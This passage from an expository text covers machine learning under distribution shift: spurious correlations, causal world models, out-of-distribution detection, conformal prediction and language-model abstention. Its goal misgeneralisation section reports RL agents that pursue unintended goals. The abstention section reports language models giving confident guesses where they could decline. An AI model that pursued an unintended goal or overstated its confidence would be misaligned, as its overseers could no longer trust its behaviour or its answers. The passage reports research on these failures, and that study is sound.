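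The evidence on unprecedented weather is less favourable. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for places and months in which heat, cold or wind broke the record set in the training period. The physics-based system did better than three leading AI systems at nearly all lead times, although most of the AI systems did better on ordinary weather. The AI errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped at the old record. All three AI systems were of an older type that produces a single forecast. Zhang and colleagues expect newer systems that produce a range of forecasts to have the same weakness, but did not test them.

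Physics-based forecasts also depend on assumptions about the environment, but the equations of motion hold at any wind speed. That is a good reason to keep running physics-based models alongside the AI systems, even in years when the AI systems are more accurate.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A hurricane forecast can change what people do, though not the hurricane's path. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for settings in which a system's own output changes the distribution of later cases.

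Suppose an app forecasts the morning delay at a bridge. Before the app existed, the delay was always 40 minutes, so a system trained on past data forecasts 40 and passes any held-out test perfectly. Once the app is in use, some drivers go another way, and each minute of forecast delay cuts the real delay by half a minute:

actual delay = 40 − 0.5 × forecast

On the first morning the app forecasts 40 minutes and the delay is 20. Its owners retrain it on the new data, so it forecasts 20, and the delay is 30. The next forecasts are 30, 25 and 27.5, and they settle at about 26.7 minutes, the only forecast that comes true when people respond to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable.

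Retraining works here because the drivers respond weakly to the forecast. If each minute of forecast delay cut the real delay by one and a half minutes, a forecast of 40 minutes would eliminate the delay, the next forecast would be zero, and the delay would return to 40. The app's forecasts would alternate between 40 and zero indefinitely, even though a forecast of 16 minutes would have been correct.

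This case assumes that people keep responding in the same way, and no data from before the launch can test that assumption. The response may also be hostile. An opponent could have studied Parnas's missile defence and then built decoys unlike anything in its tests, so deploying the system could itself have produced cases outside the support.

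## Spurious correlations and causal structure

A classifier can also fail on ordinary pictures because it relies on the wrong part of them. Suppose we train one to tell waterbirds, such as ducks and gulls, from landbirds. Most photographs of ducks have water in the background, so the classifier may learn to label any picture of a lake "waterbird". That rule works for most photographs of ducks but fails when the duck is on a lawn.

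```
kind of bird  - - - - - -  background
            ↘            ↙
               picture
```

Each arrow in this diagram runs from a cause to its effect, so changing either the bird or the background changes the picture. The dashed line means that bird and background are correlated in the training data, although changing one would not change the other. Draining a lake, for example, doesn't change a duck's species. A classifier has to infer the bird from the picture. It can use the bird's own appearance, or it can use the background and rely on the correlation between the two. That correlation is spurious because it depends on where people photographed the birds, and it can vanish when they take photographs somewhere else.

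A spurious correlation differs from sampling noise. In a set of ten photographs, the three with a fence might all show ducks by chance, and a larger set would show that fences and ducks are unrelated. But ducks and water do occur together in the training distribution, so more photographs from the same source only confirm the link.

A spurious correlation also differs from covariate shift because it already exists in the first distribution, while covariate shift is a change between two distributions. If every picture shows the bird clearly, moving the ducks to lawns is a covariate shift, since the whole picture still determines the answer as before. The probability of a waterbird given the background does change, but this harms a classifier only if it was using the background.

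### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test of this called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, so that 95% of each kind of bird had the matching background. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses the collection to test a licensing scheme for AI systems, gives the shares of the four groups:

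| Group | Share of the 4,795 training pictures |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% |
| Landbird on water | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% (56 pictures) |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of these pictures correctly. In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on land and half on water, so the same rule would be right half the time.

The researchers trained a standard neural network, which learned to classify every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% when the four groups were weighted by their shares of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. The average can stay high because a group that makes up 1% of cases lowers it by only 0.4 percentage points, even with a 40% error rate. The network had probably memorised the few training pictures with the wrong background without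 learning much that applied to other pictures of that kind.

### X-rays and the hospitals they came from

The Waterbirds pictures are artificial, but the same thing happens with medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

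Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. A detector trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The score of 0.931 is suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the same detector scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. When the two sets are pooled, nearly three-quarters of the comparisons are between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A detector can get those right by recognising the hospital. A rule that used no image data and ranked X-rays only by hospital scored 0.861.

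A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network correctly classified every Mount Sinai X-ray as coming from the emergency department or the wards. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted.

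To find out whether the detectors exploited such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of every group had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Score on new X-rays from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

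The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the detector did on the held-out test, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. It is less clear whether the detectors got worse in Indiana, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. The detector trained on both hospitals' full data also had the highest score there. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a spurious correlation inflates test results than that it harms patients elsewhere.

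Testing at another hospital wouldn't expose every spurious correlation. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a tube in the chest to treat it, so a detector may learn to find the tube. It could do well on X-rays from any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis.

### Many rules that pass the same test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the name "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. According to research summarised in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), when several features are enough to classify the training data, networks tend to learn the easier ones. A stretch of water is probably easier to learn than the many shapes of waterbirds.

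In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently in use. For example, Camelyon17 tumour classifiers that were equally accurate on the held-out test performed very differently at a new hospital.

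Waterbirds is only partly underspecified. Held-out pictures from the training distribution would distinguish a rule based on the bird, which could reach 100% accuracy, from one based only on the background, which could reach about 95%. If every duck had been on water and every robin on land, both rules could reach 100%, and no number of extra pictures from the same source would distinguish them.

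This makes the comparison with Smith harder. Work on the specification alone would not have revealed that the model used at Thule left out the moon, but about 240 of the Waterbirds training pictures contradict the background rule. The data contain much of what a learner needs, and the fitting procedure still produces the wrong rule. That looks more like a fault in the learning than a gap in anyone's model of the world.

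The comparison partly holds, because a classifier and its held-out test can share a spurious correlation, just as a program and its specification can share an omission, and then the test won't reveal it. If the correlation is perfect, as in the imaginary case where ducks appear only on water, the missing knowledge also has to come from outside the data. Better training might be enough when the correlation is imperfect.

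### Remedies

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares several collections of data to find out which links are stable. Suppose half the birds in each of two collections are waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures in one and 80% in the other. A water background then means a 95% chance of a waterbird in the first collection and 80% in the second, whereas a duck's bill means the same in both. The method looks for features Φ and a final rule w that

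minimise the total error over all collections, provided that w is the best rule for Φ in every one of them

The background fails this condition because the best way to use it differs between the collections. If it had matched in 95% of the pictures in both, the condition would not have excluded it.

The idea was popular, but in 2020 Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that even in simple linear cases the method can fail unless there are more collections than spurious features. They also proved that in more complicated cases it can fail badly on data unlike the training data. The same year, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods of this kind and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well.

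Worst-group training uses additional information, a group label for every training picture, to minimise the error of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average error. At first this did not help on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare. Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% accuracy on the worst group with either kind of training. The network already classified nearly every training picture correctly, so the worst group had almost no training error left to reduce.

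The researchers then prevented the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping early. After they had tuned each method, the Waterbirds results were:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Extra weight for rare groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group | 93.5% | 91.4% |

These are large gains for a modest loss on average. But the researchers tuned the methods on a separate set in which each kind of bird was split evenly between the backgrounds. They acknowledged that tuning would be harder with the skewed data most projects have.

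Another method takes less computation because it retrains only the last layer. Most of a neural network turns a picture into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies these by weights and adds them up, much as the apple classifier did with its grey dots. The method trains the network in the ordinary way, then refits the last layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 92.3% accuracy for this method on the worst Waterbirds group, against 91.6% for worst-group training. Ordinary training had evidently produced good features for the birds, but the last layer was giving too much weight to the background, so there is good evidence that the data contained the information needed to classify the birds.

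These methods work less well when the data within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species in a rare Waterbirds group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell considerably. Last-layer retraining also did much worse after a similar change to a dataset of coloured digits.

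Waterbirds is still a standard test in 2026, and much of the research is now about using fewer group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts competing methods by whether they need group labels for all the training data, only for the tuning data, or not at all. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also lists the labels each method uses.

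Those labels depend on knowledge of the world, because somebody must suspect that the water matters before labelling a picture "on water". The suspicion can be inexact. When Sagawa and colleagues grouped the celebrity photos by lipstick and four irrelevant features instead of by sex, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the right groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. But nobody at first would have thought to group Mount Sinai's X-rays by whether the archive had inverted their colours.

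### What a system must know to withstand every shift

A system that did well however the backgrounds, birds and cameras changed would seem to need some knowledge of what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their paper, a causal model is a diagram like the one above, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. It can predict the effects of changing a variable, which correlations alone generally can't.

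Their theorem is about an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to score well on some measure of success. It makes these assumptions:

- A fixed list of variables describes the surroundings and includes every common cause.
- The agent's action doesn't alter the variables that its success depends on.
- The best action depends on how probable the different states of the surroundings are.
- The agent chooses the best action after any change to individual variables, or any random mixture of such changes, when told what has changed.

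Apart from rare coincidences in the probabilities, the agent's choices are then enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that influences its success. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good choices under all these changes.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a program decides whether to treat a tree for blight without inspecting it, and treatment is worthwhile if the chance of blight is above 50%. We ask what it would do if someone gave blight to a fraction q of the trees, chosen at random, and left the others alone. If the normal chance is p, the chance of blight becomes

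q + (1 − q)p

If the program starts treating at q = 37.5%, then p must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. We then ask the same questions about trees whose leaves someone keeps wet. If the program now starts treating at about 16.7%, p has risen to 40%, so we can infer from its choices that wet leaves cause blight. We get the rest of the diagram by repeating this for the causes of wet leaves, and then for their causes.

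The theorem also explains why labelled data from one source are often not enough. Such data usually can't show whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. The shed's staff faced this question when they chose between covariate shift and label shift for the load of bruised apples, and they could answer it only because they knew that bruises change how an apple looks in a photograph, not the other way round.

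Smith wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. Richens and Everitt's theorem is part of such a theory, since it connects how well a system performs under change to how accurate its causal knowledge must be. But it doesn't cover the failure at Thule. The theorem starts from a list of variables, and Richens and Everitt note that a change to the list itself doesn't fit naturally into their framework. A warning system could make the best decision for every change in missiles, aircraft and weather without representing the moon at all. The theorem also doesn't help check that a system does well under every change, which would take either very many trials or a good causal model to begin with.

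Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that stays in one unchanging environment but has to achieve many different goals, each with up to n steps. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices reveal P with an error of at most

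√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 11 percentage points, and for n = 1,001 it is at most 2.5. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to surroundings that they can only partly observe.

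Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new surroundings takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. Success at many tasks is therefore not enough to show that a system will withstand a shift. Current systems that explicitly learn to predict the effects of their actions are also far from the theorem's ideal agent. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that most of those tested planned successfully far less often after even mild changes to what they observed.

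### When the shortcut is a goal

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A spurious correlation can then affect what the program pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else gives any reward.

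The researchers trained a program on 100,000 computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The program still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same reward, and the program had learned to go right.

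The program had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the actor continued through it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor and critic had apparently learned different shortcuts, neither of which relied on the coin.

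Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which a program gets stuck or acts at random. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, since a capable program with the wrong goal can cause much worse results than an incapable one. The reward was not the cause either, since it was given only for the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain how an AI system could acquire goals its developers did not intend.

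*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behaviour in other kinds of system. One program had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that went in the wrong order, the program kept following it despite repeated penalties. The researchers also gave a language model ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask for the values before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?"

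In another of their games, apples gave a reward, monsters gave a penalty, and shields gave protection but no reward. A program trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. Only apples had ever given a reward, so the training data did distinguish the goal of collecting apples from that of collecting shields, but as with Waterbirds, that wasn't enough. Training on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

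More varied training also helped in CoinRun, where putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the program far more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training most often on the levels where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score. In one game, this kept the program from learning the wrong goal when only 1% of the available levels distinguished it from the right one, whereas choosing levels at random did not. The designers still have to supply those levels, either because they thought of a variation such as moving the coin or by luck.

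## Recognising unfamiliar cases and declining to answer

Designers can't anticipate every variation, but they might build a system that recognises unfamiliar cases and doesn't try to answer them itself. This would be a partial reply to Smith, because the system would still rely on an incomplete model of the world but would stop answering where that model no longer applied. It would need out-of-distribution detection, which is a way to decide whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. It would also need a rule for abstention, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person.

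### When declining is cheaper

The engineer C. K. Chow gave the best-known rule for abstention in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, declining costs D, and the system's preferred answer is right with probability p. Answering then costs (1 − p)E on average, so it is cheaper than declining when

(1 − p)E < D, or equivalently p > 1 − D/E

If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the system should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 80%. It doesn't need to know p exactly. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%.

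Suppose the packing shed loses £1 on every wrongly sorted apple and pays 8p for a worker to take a second look. The threshold is then 92%. The table divides 1,000 apples by the classifier's confidence, which we assume is accurate:

| Confidence | Apples | Mistakes | Share answered, down to this row | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 800 | 4 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 100 | 5 | 90% | 1.0% |
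| 90% | 60 | 6 | 96% | 1.6% |
| 62.5% | 40 | 15 | 100% | 3.0% |

Chow's rule accepts the answers in the top two rows, leaving nine mistakes and 100 apples to check by hand. This costs £17 if the worker is always right. Accepting every answer would cost £30, and checking every apple by hand would cost £80.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage as the share of cases answered and risk as the error rate on those cases. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. On the shed's curve, risk starts at 0.5%, rises gradually until coverage reaches 96%, and nearly doubles between there and full coverage.

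A hospital may not be able to put a missed tumour and an hour of a doctor's time in the same units, as Chow's rule requires. It can instead choose a point on the curve by capping the risk or fixing the coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and decline those where it is highest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that declines enough cases to keep the risk below a level set by the user, with high probability.

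Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds don't help with the tennis ball that the fruit classifier called an apple with 93.6% confidence. The ball clears the shed's threshold of 92% because the classifier's confidence only compares apples with pears and plums.

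El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied how to avoid all mistakes without declining everything. Their method finds every rule in a given set that fits the training data, and answers only where all those rules agree. Suppose an apple is ripe when its sugar content exceeds some unknown level, and the training apples were unripe up to 10% and ripe from 12%. Any level between 10% and 12% fits the data, so the method declines to classify apples in that range and classifies the rest.

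If the true rule is in the set, every answer is right even when the mix of apples changes, though the system may decline more often. But if a new variety ripens at 8%, the rules all give the same wrong answer for an apple with 9% sugar. The guarantee can also leave many cases unanswered. For classifiers that add up weighted inputs, as the shed's first one did, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which any method that guarantees no mistakes has to decline every case.

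### Four ways to measure familiarity

A detector scores each input for familiarity and rejects those that score below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar cases.

The simplest score is the largest softmax percentage, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. If the classifier gives no class a high percentage, the detector rejects the input. The detector accepts the tennis ball because the classifier gives one class a very high percentage.

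The energy score, from 2020, keeps some of the information that softmax discards:

energy = −log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) )

Here z₁ to z_K are the classifier's raw scores. The tennis ball's scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −4.1. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same percentages but an energy of about 5.9, and the detector could then reject the ball, because it treats high energy as a sign of unfamiliarity. However, ordinary training includes no tennis balls, so nothing in it pushes the ball's scores down.

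Another approach uses the list of features that a neural network computes just before its last layer. The detector's designers run all the training pictures through the network and record the average list μ for each class, along with a table Σ of how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new picture with features f, the detector calculates

distance² = (f − μ) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)ᵀ

for every class and keeps the smallest result. If the features vary independently, this adds up the squares of how many standard deviations each one is from its average. A picture that is three standard deviations out on one feature and one on another scores 9 + 1 = 10.

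The fourth method trains a generative model to estimate how probable each possible picture is, and rejects pictures with a low probability. This seems closest to the definition of out-of-distribution, but it has failed in a surprising way.

### Why the scores mislead

In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to images like those in their training data.

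A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. It is 1.5^400 times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 600 heads that nearly every real series is one of them, and anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would suspect a different coin. Similarly, a plain, smooth picture may be individually probable but unlike almost everything in the training data.

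Confidence can mislead just as badly. Also in 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of neural network becomes almost completely certain of its answer far from the training data, in nearly every direction. Its internal units pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero, like those in the aircraft networks that Reluplex checked. As an input moves further in one direction, the units eventually stop switching on and off. From then on the scores change at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 3 means 95% confidence, and a gap of 30 gives the other class a probability of about one in ten trillion. Real photographs can't go that far because brightness has a maximum, but the theorem shows that these networks can't be relied on to give low confidence when an input is far from the training data.

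*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that adjusting the scores can't fix such failures. Softmax and energy scores reflect how sure the classifier is about which label to choose, and feature distances reflect whether the features are unusual. An input can come from a different distribution even when the classifier is sure of its label and the features are ordinary. Generative models have a related problem, because they estimate only how probable a picture is under the training distribution. To judge whether the picture probably came from a different distribution, the detector would also need to know how probable it is under that distribution, and the training data can't supply that.

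Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance to detect dogs. This method ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random training-type picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had learned what separates cats from trucks, which is little help in separating cats from dogs. Networks were also often uncertain about ordinary pictures that contained several objects, so the detectors confused these with unfamiliar ones.

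In tests of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on the classifier's scores were set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. At that setting, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures a day and ten are unfamiliar. A detector with those error rates would reject about 500 familiar pictures and fewer than four unfamiliar ones each day. Staff would probably come to ignore it, as operators on the DEW Line ignored the radio fence.

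Larger networks were better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, but detection improved slowly with size. The researchers trained a separate classifier to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones using the features of the largest network, which had been trained on pictures from across the internet. Its error on a hard test was still more than 5%. Ordinary detectors, which have no examples of the unfamiliar pictures to learn from, did worse. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd pictures improved detection on most tests, but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions. According to Li and colleagues, Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple baseline, by then nine years old, still tended to match the best methods in 2025, even on more demanding benchmarks.

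Their argument shows that the detectors make unavoidable errors, but the detectors can still be useful, because a score that measures the wrong thing can be correlated with the right one. It may also be a mistake to reject every unfamiliar case. If a tumour classifier works well on a new hospital's images, a detector that rejects them all because of their staining does more harm than good. Li and colleagues make much the same point when they ask designers to choose between coping with a change and detecting it.

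### When detection can be learned

Valiant's guarantees hold for any distribution, but no such guarantee is possible for detecting unfamiliar cases, because the learner has examples only of familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues proved this in 2022 and extended the proof in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). If familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap, in general no method learns to tell them apart, however much data it has. Even when the cases don't overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The paper concludes that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

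Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, agree that separation alone is too weak, since any finite set of examples fits infinitely many divisions between familiar and unfamiliar. But they prove that detection is possible if unfamiliar cases always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar ones. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and with more examples it rejects fewer familiar ones. If the familiar cases also fit within a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

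These conditions may explain why detectors often do better on benchmarks than the pessimistic theorems would suggest, because many benchmarks use unfamiliar pictures very different from the familiar ones. But τ is another environment assumption, and whether it holds depends on what the system measures. At Thule, echoes from the moon and from a missile could give the same measured distance, so the repair had to rely on a different property.

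### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the question of what counts as unfamiliar. It gives a set of possible answers, and promises that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. In the "split" version, the designers set aside some labelled cases after training. Suppose the fruit classifier has 99 of these and its owners want to be right 90% of the time:

1. For each of the 99 pictures, subtract the share that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. This is the picture's strangeness.
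2. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new picture, list every label whose strangeness would be at most 0.7, which means every label with a share of at least 30%.

If a new picture gets 55% for apple, 40% for pear and 5% for plum, the set is {apple, pear}, and a worker can decide between them. The set omits the right label only when the new picture is stranger than the 90th of the 99, which happens at most 10% of the time if the 99 pictures and the new one are exchangeable. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but the sets will be larger.

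The tennis ball's set is {apple}, which does not indicate that anything is wrong. The 90% is also an average over cases, so it may not hold if the mix of cases changes. Suppose the shed applies the method to bruises, and its sets contain the right answer for 92% of sound apples and 67% of bruised ones. If 8% of apples are bruised, the average is 90%. In a load where half the apples are bruised, the average falls to 79.5%.

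Calibrating each label separately would fix this, because the 90% guarantee would then hold for bruised apples and for sound ones, whatever the mix. The guarantee would still depend on bruises looking the same as before, so new lamps could break it. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift by reweighting the set-aside cases, as in importance weighting. That requires the right weights, and it can't cover conditions missing from the old cases, such as fog. A shift doesn't always make the sets unreliable, as the online comments and product reviews in WILDS showed, but the method can't guarantee in advance that it won't.

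### Language models that guess

A language model can decline in plain words, and often should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give their dog when the prescription is for 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out.

The researchers assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others concern events after the model's training. For mathematics and science, they deleted the information that came before the final question in ordinary problems. Another language model judged whether each response declined to give a definite answer. This judging model agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

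Size made almost no difference to how often models declined when they should. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at this. Two such models declined 24% less often on average than the versions without that training, even in mathematics and science. Some reasoning models expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the finding suggests that they sometimes failed to act on signs of a problem they had already detected.

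Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame on grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 75% the penalty is 3, so an answer that is right with probability p scores on average

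p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only when p exceeds 75%. It is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction.

The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how ordinary scoring can reward the less reliable system. On 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% of questions answered correctly against 16.0%, but it answered 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest.

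In February 2026 the researchers gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rules in the prompt. The models nearly always declined more often as the stated penalty for a mistake rose, so they could follow Chow's rule to some extent. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to everything. Their makers have since released stronger models, which should score higher because they can answer more questions correctly, but they can still be overconfident on the rest.

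Better grading also can't supply missing knowledge about the world. If a fact has changed since training, the training data may justify high confidence in the old answer. On one set of AbstentionBench questions whose answers had changed in this way, the more accurate models were worse at abstaining.

### Whether the detector needs a detector

A detector depends on its own description of what is familiar, whether that is a threshold, a list of features or a distance τ. A critic in Smith's tradition could object that this description is another model of the world, with its own gaps. Adding a second detector to catch the first one's mistakes doesn't solve this, because the second also depends on such a description.

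The reply is that a detector doesn't have to be complete to be useful. It only has to fail in different places from the system it guards:

P(undetected mistake) = P(mistake) × P(detector misses it, given a mistake)

If a classifier is wrong on 3% of cases and the detector misses a fifth of those mistakes, 0.6% of cases are undetected errors. If the detector is fooled by every case that fools the classifier, the figure is the full 3%. The regress therefore does no harm in itself, and the rate of undetected errors depends on how often the detector and the classifier fail on the same cases.

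Detectors built on the same network often make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues added a feature-distance score to a softmax score to see whether each would detect cases the other missed. The combination helped some networks recognise pictures of textures as unfamiliar, but gave no clear advantage on two other collections. Both scores come from the same features, so if the network hasn't learned what separates dogs from cats, neither score can reflect that difference.

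Kalai and colleagues got better results with a simple check. They had each language model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent, and they counted inconsistent answers as declining. The results for GPT-5 imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. The check can work even though it uses the same model throughout, because a model that hasn't learned a date tends to give a different one each time. It would not catch an error that the model repeats, and about a quarter of the remaining answers were wrong.

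A separate source of information probably gives the best protection. Volvo's braking system, which had its own radar and did not use Uber's labels, avoided the Tempe collision in most simulations. This evidence comes from one accident, but it is consistent with the formula.

None of this fully answers the objection, because designers can measure how often a detector misses mistakes only on the kinds of unfamiliar cases that they or others have thought of or come across. The 0.6% is an estimate for a particular distribution of such cases.

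### Declining when there is little time

Chow's D represents the consequences of the system declining to answer. At the shed, a worker picks up the apple, and the delay hardly matters. But if the person taking over has only a few minutes, D includes that person's mistakes.

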